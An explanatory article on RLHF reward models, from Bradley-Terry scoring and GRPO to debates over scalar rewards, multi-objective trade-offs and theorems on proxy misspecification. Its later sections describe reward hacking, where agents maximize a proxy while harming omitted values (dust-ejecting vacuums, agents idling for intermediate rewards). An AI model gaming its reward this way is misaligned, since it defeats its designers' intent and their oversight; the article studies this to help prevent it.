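# Dense, multidimensional reward models for RLHF and the limits of a single preference score

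## How a reward model turns human judgments into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it for goals that people can recognize in an example but don't know how to write as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. For language models, people usually compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The reward model gives each complete answer a single score. Many researchers now study what that score leaves out, and whether separate scores for different qualities, or for parts of an answer, would train better models.

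In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared short segments of an agent's behavior, and those comparisons replaced the reward that the environment normally supplies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the recipe for language models that much later work modifies. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The team first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good answers written by the contractors. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors.

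Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way over those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number (a scalar reward) in place of a next word. The raters never gave such a number, though. They only put one answer above another, and each such choice is a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the winner. The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

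$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

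$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost. If the winner leads by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. Only differences enter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

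### Training the policy on the score

The model in training is the policy: a rule that gives, for any text so far, a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). RLHF changes the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is a proxy reward, which training optimizes in place of what people want, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those the raters compared. The penalty discourages the policy from producing such answers and from reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. Some recipes omit the penalty;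 *AgentMath* (2025), which describes a system for mathematical reasoning, does so to make the policy explore more.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, makes tokens more likely when the answer is better than a separate value model predicted, and less likely when it is worse. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the objective also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value in one update.

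Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the limit on each update and does away with the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

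Four answers with rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 get advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training raises the probability of the first answer, lowers that of the last, and has almost no effect on the middle two. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the advantages when almost all answers in a group are right, or almost all wrong, because the standard deviation is then small. In a group of 64 (the size in *DeepSeekMath*) with rewards of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a lone right answer gets an advantage of 7.9, whereas a right answer gets 1 when half the group is right.

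A reward model is also useful without further training. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

### What a single comparison leaves out

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. Answer A is "Three to four days." Answer B gives the same figure but is warm and well organized, offers storage tips, and adds that thorough reheating makes older rice safe. The reheating claim is false, because bacteria can leave a toxin in rice that survives cooking. A rater picks B, and the data set gains one line containing the prompt, the two answers, and a mark for B. That line doesn't show which quality decided the choice, where the error is, how strong the preference was, or whether other raters would disagree.

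The rater may have enjoyed the tone and missed the error, or noticed the error and thought it minor, but the label is the same either way. The reward model can only infer the reason statistically from thousands of other pairs, and if friendliness and error tend to occur together in those pairs, it has little evidence for separating their effects. The reason also depends on the rater's instructions, which the label doesn't record. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the ranking of the rice answers could have reversed between the two stages. Their raters also marked whether an answer hallucinated, gave harmful advice or ignored an explicit constraint, but the reward model's loss doesn't include these marks.

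B has one false sentence among several good ones, but it gets a single score for the whole answer. GRPO in its basic form gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training makes the false sentence and the storage tips more likely together or less likely together, depending on how well B scores. PPO's value model can give tokens different amounts of credit, but it has to learn how from the same final score.

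Raw preference data often records how strongly a rater prefers one response, but this information is often discarded before training. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how some early RLHF projects had raters place each choice on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, then reduced it to a binary label for the reward model, so a very slight preference counted the same as a strong one.

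The last omission is how other raters would judge the answers. Raters in the OpenAI project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second rater could easily prefer A of the two rice answers. Collecting more labels helps only partly, because the Bradley-Terry model represents every split with a single quantity, the gap between the two scores. A 73 to 27 split gives a fitted gap of 1 whether the raters all found the answers close and chose on a whim or belonged to two camps with firm, opposite tastes.

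A single score seems to capture most of what is predictable about which answer raters will prefer. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of raters whose labels they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, which is close to the rate at which raters agree with each other. But the test labels, like the training labels, record only which answer won, so a model could do well on the test while giving B's false sentence full credit.

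### Dense rewards and multidimensional rewards

People who call for a richer signal can mean two different things. A dense reward arrives at many points within an answer. A multidimensional reward consists of several numbers, one for each attribute (a named quality such as accuracy or tone) or each type of error. Neither implies the other, as the rice answer shows:

| | One number | Several numbers |
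|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | a score for answer B | an accuracy score and a tone score for answer B |
| At many points | a score after each sentence of B | an accuracy score and a tone score after each sentence of B |

*DeepSeekMath* describes a reward that is dense but one-dimensional. In one variant of its training, a reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it. An error late in the solution therefore lowers the advantage of the tokens that led up to it, but not that of a correct final line after it. This variant outperformed the one with a single reward at the end. Step rewards help locate an error but would not separate accuracy from tone. Separate scores for each quality, given once at the end, would distinguish accuracy from tone but not show where the error occurred.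 Whether a reward captures strength of preference and disagreement among raters depends mostly on what developers ask the raters and how much of their answers they keep.

PPO and GRPO both need a single advantage for each token, so separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and tone must be combined at some point. Any rule that does this is a scalarization, and the simplest is a weighted sum. Suppose answer A gets 5 for accuracy and 2 for tone, and answer B gets 3 and 5. With equal weights, B wins 4.0 to 3.5. With 70% of the weight on accuracy, A wins 4.1 to 3.6. Most training methods scalarize at some point, including many whose reward models output several scores. With separate scores, someone has to set the trade-off explicitly, whereas in ordinary RLHF the raters make it implicitly each time they compare two answers. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on RLHF, the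 single score then reflects helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's culture and the interface on the screen.

### Testing a reward model

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, meaning how often it scores the better answer higher. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. One part tests questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong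 one, without scoring some right answers much higher than others.

A reward model with high accuracy does not necessarily produce a good policy. Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of best-of-16 selection. The relationship was much weaker when they used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models. Once a reward model was decent, a higher benchmark score brought almost no further gain. Some top-scoring reward models did poorly because they started from a different checkpoint than the policy, such as another fine-tuned version of the same base model. The year before, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had reported that among the best reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

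A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. The same is true of its performance in best-of-n, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. The training update, however, depends on how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that if a reward model barely separates the answers a policy is likely to write, the policy improves slowly, however accurate the ranking. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger. To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but left only small gaps between the scores. The policy improved more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models, the best of which ranked only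 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly.

The result is limited because the experiment used another reward model in place of human preference and the runs were short. In longer runs, the inaccurate reward models may lead to reward hacking. The experiment's algorithm also lacks GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which should cancel a uniform compression of the gaps.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score has almost no effect if the policy rarely writes the answer. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help if the policy writes that answer often and would otherwise settle on it. Metrics that weight mistakes by their harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though their predictions were sometimes still weak.

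Accuracy also doesn't measure whether responses given a 73% chance of being preferred are actually preferred about 73% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, with exceptions.

A reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. If it picks the curt rice answer because it is shorter, the choice is still scored as correct. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write out a rationale before their verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts only weakly predicted the quality of the policies trained with these models. A measure that also considered the rationale predicted it far better, with a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark.

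## The dispute over whether one number can express a goal

Better data and better tests can make a reward model's score more accurate, but they can't settle whether a single score can express what people want. Reinforcement learning researchers were arguing about this before RLHF existed. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization of the expected value" of a running total of scalar rewards. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximization of reward, so an agent that learns to maximize even a simple reward in a rich enough environment could become generally intelligent.

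Silver and his co-authors gave the example of an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and start a pebble-collecting company. For agents with several goals, they wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regarded methods that keep several rewards separate as solutions to special cases.

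### The reply to *Reward is enough*

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) makes two independent claims, one about capability and one about safety. It argues that maximizing a scalar reward can't account for all of intelligence, and that building general AI this way would be unwise even if it worked.

Much of their case on capability comes from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, social contact and the avoidance of pain, and the relative importance of these drives isn't fixed. The brain values food more when the animal is hungry, for example. They also argue that an agent that observes each component of its reward can keep learning about all of them, including those that currently count for little. If it observes only the total, it can't tell what each component contributed, so it has no basis for adapting when priorities change.

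The biological evidence is the weaker part. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet it produced animals with many drives, which is roughly what Silver and his co-authors would predict. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an artificial agent might also develop internal rewards, though they think it more practical to design them directly. A reward that is larger for food when the agent is hungry is still a scalar reward, as long as hunger counts as part of the agent's situation. The argument about changing priorities is stronger, because adding the components together destroys information.

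On safety, they compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. They would give an agent explicit objectives for safety and ethics, and have it defer to a person or shut down when it is unsure which trade-off people want. Separate rewards would also make its decisions easier to review. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that is asked why it destroyed a vase. With a scalar reward, the robot can only report that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate rewards, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority given to the dog.

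This argument for systems that people can inspect and correct would hold even if a scalar reward could produce every form of intelligence. Separate rewards still don't protect against a harm that none of them measures, and Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their approach wouldn't guarantee control of a superhuman system.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis too vague to mean much, and Glukhov (2022) argued that no form of reward maximization fully accounts for intelligence.

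### What a weighted sum can't select

Silver and his co-authors are right that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of goals, but a weighted combination can't represent every reasonable way to trade them off. For example, three policies might answer questions about removing mold from a bathroom. Policy A gives thorough instructions that include mixing two cleaners, which releases a toxic gas. Policy B refuses to answer. Policy C gives vague advice that is safer than A's but has gaps. Each policy always gives the same kind of answer. The weight on helpfulness is $w$.

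| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $w$ | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so A or B beats C whatever the weights. A rule that maximizes the lower of the two scores picks C. None of the three policies is at least as good as another on both scores, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of options that can't improve on one score without losing on another. C lies in a concave region of the front, and as Vamplew and colleagues point out, no weighted sum favors an option there.

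A defender of weighted sums can reply that nobody needs C, because a policy that alternates between A and B averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both counts. In general, mixing policies fills in any inward dents in the Pareto front, and every point on the resulting front is optimal for some set of weights. However, with equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, so the weighted sum gives no reason to prefer the balanced mixture to A alone. In RLHF, the KL penalty would break the tie, but only by keeping the two kinds of answer in the starting policy's proportions.

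The bigger problem is that a person who asks about mold once gets one answer. Under the alternating policy, half the users get instructions that could poison them and the other half get a refusal. Hayes and colleagues draw the same distinction for a commuter, who may want to balance cost and comfort on average over many journeys or within each journey, and who needs a different method in each case. With $h$ for an answer's helpfulness and $s$ for its harmlessness, the alternating policy gets

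$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}[h],\, \mathbb{E}[s]\big) = 0.5 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min(h, s)\big] = 0$$

Policy C gets 0.45 on both measures. So alternating is better if balance matters only across the whole set of answers, and C is better if each answer has to be balanced.

The measure on the right is a scalar reward, because it gives each answer a single number. The example therefore counts against fixed weighted sums, but not against scalar rewards in general.

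Hayes and colleagues describe engineers who wanted a wet clutch, a part of a vehicle's transmission, to engage both quickly and smoothly. A controller trained on one scalar reward performed acceptably. Researchers later tried several ways of combining the two aims and found better controllers. That shows the first reward was a poor choice, but a better scalar reward might have matched the later results.

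### Markovian rewards and the weighted-sum theorem

The formal results are about Markovian rewards, a narrower class than all single-number rewards. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the most recent step, meaning the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state that followed. A reward of 1 for drinking is Markovian, but a reward for fetching food or water, whichever the agent has collected less of, is Markovian only if the state records how much of each it has collected. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of Markovian rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count for less.

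Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when one Markovian reward can replace several. Given rewards $R_1, \dots, R_k$, each policy $\pi$ has $k$ values $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_k(\pi)$, its expected totals under each reward. A multi-objective task is any rule that ranks policies by these values. They proved that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a rule's ranking of all policies only if a fixed weighted sum $w_1R_1 + \dots + w_kR_k$ gives the same ranking.

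The reason is that expected totals are linear. For any Markovian reward $R$,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} m_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

where $m_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted. The values $J_1, \dots, J_k$ are linear in these frequencies, and so is the value of any reward meant to replace them. If the replacement also depends on the policy only through $J_1, \dots, J_k$, it has to be a linear combination of them. The theorem extends a result that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which derives a group's utility as a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

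Maximizing the lowest value therefore cannot be expressed as a Markovian reward, except where the same reward is lowest for every policy. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from similar degenerate cases, three other goals cannot be either: strict priority (harmlessness first, helpfulness only to break ties), meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximizing one value while keeping another above a minimum.

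Whether a Markovian reward can express a goal depends largely on whether the goal is a full ranking of policies or a single optimal policy. If a chosen policy always takes the same action in the same state, a Markovian reward can always make it optimal by giving 0 for the chosen action and −1 for any other. But whoever writes that reward must already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate also argue that training rarely finds the optimum in a complex environment, so a reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly.

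Even under the easier definition, Markovian rewards cannot express some sets of acceptable policies. Skalse and Abate use the example "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal under a Markovian reward, then so is any policy that switches between them, which the instruction forbids. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks, and it provided efficient algorithms that construct such a reward for a given task or determine that none exists.

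Richer ways of specifying goals exist, but they have drawbacks too. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms and found none that could express nearly everything and was also easy to optimize with current techniques.

### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other side and asked what a person's preferences must be like for a scalar reward to be sufficient. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among lotteries over histories. A Markovian reward can represent the goal exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

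- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Having no view isn't allowed.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if one option is best and another worst, some lottery between them is exactly as good as any option in the middle.

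These four guarantee that a number can represent the value of each whole history. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, makes it possible to build that number up one step at a time. It requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the added step. The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus a discounted value for the rest:

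$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step and $h$ is the rest of the history. The goal "always go in the same direction" violates this axiom, because a first step to the left makes a second step to the left better and a first step to the right makes it worse.

Given the theorem, anyone who thinks a Markovian reward can't express a goal should be able to name the axiom (or background assumption) that the goal violates. The rule that maximizes the lower of two averages violates independence. Under that rule, policy C beats policy A, 0.45 to 0. Mixing each half and half with policy B gives averages of (0.5, 0.5) for A and B and (0.225, 0.725) for C and B, so the mixture with A wins, 0.5 to 0.225. Mixing both policies with B in the same proportion has reversed the preference, which independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for goals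 with a constraint, such as maximizing one reward while keeping the average of another above zero.

Independence is hard to reject for one person facing one lottery, because only one of the outcomes will happen. But when a developer's policy answers millions of people, all the outcomes will happen to someone. It seems reasonable for the developer to care about the overall mix, so such a reversal may not be irrational.

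Developers might also reject continuity or completeness. Someone who believes that no gain in helpfulness could justify any increase in the chance of a serious harm rejects continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a reward function can encode only goals that allow all outcomes to be compared and measured on a common scale. People who think that justice and mercy sometimes can't be compared would say their own goals don't meet this condition.

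### Scalar utility that nobody knows yet

The best defense of scalars is that a company releasing a model has to choose one policy, and choosing consistently among many options requires a ranking. A consistent ranking of a finite set of policies can always be written as numbers. The company makes a trade-off even if it doesn't state the weights, and even the rule that picks policy C combines two scores into one.

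Many researchers who work on multiple objectives accept that one number can express a goal. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) start from the premise that someone reduces the values of each policy to a single utility before a policy is used, perhaps only in their head. They object to doing this before training, and describe three situations in which it causes problems.

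In one case, the weights on the objectives are unknown until later. A public transport system has to balance travel time against pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. If planning takes longer than a day, it makes sense to compute a set of plans in advance that contains the best one for every price. In a second case, nobody can state the weights, perhaps because a new train line would spoil a beautiful view or because the decision belongs to a committee whose members disagree. People usually find it easier to choose among real alternatives than to put numbers on hypothetical trade-offs, so the system should offer them several policies. In the third case, the weights are known but the rule for combining the objectives isn't a weighted sum. Converting the problem to one with an ordinary reward may then require the state to record so much of the past that the problem becomes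 intractable.

Hayes and colleagues add that choosing weights in advance is partly guesswork, because doubling the weight on a power plant's output, for example, doesn't double the output. Engineers set the weights, observe the resulting behavior and adjust, without learning what other weights would have produced. The procedure also gives engineers a decision that belongs to someone else, such as a government managing a reservoir. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that learning several policies and letting the decision-maker choose can be worthwhile even with only one reward.

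On this view, Roijers and colleagues can accept that a scalar utility exists and still reject a scalar reward fixed before training. They propose preparing policies for different trade-offs and choosing one only after the user's preferences are known.

### Which results apply to RLHF on single answers

Most of this theory is about agents that act over many steps, while RLHF usually scores one complete answer. The Markovian restriction hardly matters for RLHF of this kind, because a language model's state is the prompt and all the text so far, so a reward on the last token can depend on the whole answer. In early work on simulated robots, where people compared short clips of behavior, the reward couldn't depend on everything that came before. Subramani and colleagues note that the reward models in such work score individual transitions, which assumes that a Markovian reward can express the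 task.

Skalse and Abate's result on risk doesn't carry over to text either. Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. The theorem shows that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new Markovian reward can build this caution into the totals for all possible histories. Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, in which each state can arise in only one way, but they consider it unimportant because using it takes detailed knowledge of the environment. For text it takes almost none, since every partial answer has exactly one history and developers can apply any transformation to the final score.

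The weighted-sum theorem applies to single answers, but only for rules about averages. No fixed score for each answer can reproduce the ranking "as helpful as possible on average, with at most 1% of answers harmful". The theorem does not prevent a developer who wants each answer to be balanced from scoring it by the lower of its two ratings. If the developer instead adds the ratings with fixed weights, training will favor answers like A's or B's over answers like C's, and a user who sees only one of them does not benefit from A and B averaging out well.

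The fifth of Bowling and colleagues' axioms imposes no constraint when there is only one step, but the other four still matter. The problem of unknown utility also still matters, because raters make implicit trade-offs long before anyone knows who will use the model or what those users would have preferred.

The sequential limits apply again when a language model works as an agent and collects rewards over many actions. One of them concerns instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Skalse and Abate proved that some Markovian reward captures such an instruction in any one known environment, but that no single reward captures it in every environment, except in trivial cases. For an agent that manages files, penalizing every deletion would be too strict where backups exist, but removing the penalty would be too lax where they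 don't.

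## What optimization does to harms the reward leaves out

Rules for combining rewards, such as a weighted sum or a minimum, only work on rewards that someone has already written down. Writing them down is easy for a board game, because the rules fix every legal move and define the winner. For a robot in a city or a language model with access to a computer, designers can name only some of the outcomes they want and some of the harms they fear. The policy can find actions they never considered, and the reward for those actions may have nothing to do with how bad they are.

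*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. This reward works well everywhere she tests it. Then the robot encounters lava. Alice would want it to go around, but her reward has no penalty for lava, and the shortest route goes through it. In a harder version, the robot's terrain classifier wasn't trained on lava and gives it a meaningless label, so the reward for crossing is arbitrary.

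When optimization causes a harm that the reward leaves out, the harm is called a negative side effect. "Reward hacking" refers to cases such as a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect the dust again.

### A theorem about missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain assumptions, optimizing a reward that leaves out some of what people care about eventually does unlimited damage, even if the reward covers most of it.

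In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase without limit. The agent's only link to the person's interests is a proxy reward that rises with each of $J$ attributes, where $J < L$, and doesn't depend on the others. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or indefinitely if the proxy can grow without limit.

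Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimization eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. First, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

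The proof extends the same trade:

1. Pick a level of utility $u$, however low. Among all feasible states with utility of at least $u$, find the one with the highest proxy value. The first condition guarantees that it exists.
2. From that state, take a little from an omitted attribute and give it to an included one. The proxy is now higher.
3. The starting state had the highest proxy value of all states with utility of at least $u$, so the new state must have utility below $u$.
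4. An agent that pushes the proxy toward its maximum will therefore end up in states with utility below $u$. Since $u$ could be any number, there is no floor.

The first condition is also necessary. Without it, an agent could fully optimize some proxy while utility kept returning to an acceptable level. The condition typically holds when spending resources on an attribute has diminishing returns.

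Suppose a language model can divide three units of effort among an answer's completeness ($a$), tone ($b$) and accuracy ($c$), so $a + b + c = 3$. The answer's true value is $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$, but the proxy reward omits the $\ln c$ term.

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Proxy: $\ln a + \ln b$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.495 | 1.495 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −3.80 |
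| 1.49995 | 1.49995 | 0.0001 | 0.81 | −8.40 |

The first move raises both the proxy and the true value, because the model was allocating too much to accuracy. A developer who checked at that point would conclude that the proxy works. The next move raises the proxy by 0.80 and lowers the true value by 3.80. The last raises the proxy by less than 0.01 and lowers the true value by another 4.6. The proxy can never exceed 0.811, but the true value has no lower limit as $c$ approaches zero.

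This harm depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were $a + b + c$, it would be 3 in every row, and neglecting accuracy would do no harm. The harm would also be limited if accuracy had a floor. With a floor of 0.01, the true value would fall no lower than −3.80.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a recommender system in the same way. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the last is extremely hard to measure. When the system optimizes a proxy built from revenue and engagement quality, overall utility rises at first and then falls below where it began. The same happens with a proxy built from any other pair of these attributes.

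It is unclear how far this result applies to real systems. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised doubts about whether the results apply to current systems and described the conditions as hard to interpret. In one reviewer's rough restatement of the theorem, an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. That makes the result sound almost obvious, but it leaves out the useful explanation of why the agent would go there, which is that sacrificing the omitted attribute frees resources for the others. In RLHF, some attributes involve this tradeoff and others don't. Time spent checking facts can't go into polish, but a clearer answer may also be more accurate. Training also usually stops well before the proxy reaches its maximum.

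### More dimensions help if they cover what matters

Adding accuracy to the proxy in the example would help even if the developer got its weight badly wrong. If accuracy has a tenth of its correct weight, the agent maximizes the proxy at $a = b = 1.43$ and $c = 0.14$, where the true value is −1.23. That is worse than the starting point, but the loss now has a limit, which it did not have when the proxy left accuracy out.

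Splitting completeness into breadth and detail, however, would add a dimension without protecting accuracy any better. A reward can have a dozen dimensions and still omit the one that matters, and a rubric (a list of grading criteria) has the same weakness when none of its criteria covers a fault. The theorem applies to any proxy that leaves something out, so even covering 99 of 100 attributes gives no guarantee.

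Replacing a single preference score with a list of attributes can make the reward miss more harms. A rater who compares two whole answers may react to anything in them, including faults no one thought to list. A reward model trained on those comparisons reflects such faults, though only as far as raters notice them. A sum of attribute scores reflects only the listed attributes and whatever correlates with them. It is therefore safer to add attribute scores to an overall judgment than to replace it with them.

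An extra dimension can also do harm if it rewards a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that can reach a goal worth a large reward $M$ but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before trying again. The proxy reward matches the true reward except that it also gives $M/20$ for each step spent at an intermediate stage. If $M$ is 100 and the agent needs about 1,000 steps between visits to the goal, pursuing the goal earns around 0.1 per step, while waiting at the intermediate stage earns 5, so the agent waits there forever. A developer who rewards citations because they tend to support accuracy takes a similar risk.

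### When a proxy is hackable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what happens when an agent pushes a proxy to its limit. A stricter question is whether improving the proxy could ever make things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

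where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. Ties don't count, so a proxy that misses some distinctions can still be unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though its true value is 1 and theirs is 2. Ignoring differences in importance can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

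These safe cases depend on the robot never acting at random. With the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic 60% of the time, and nothing otherwise, gets 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the worse robot higher, so the pair is hackable.

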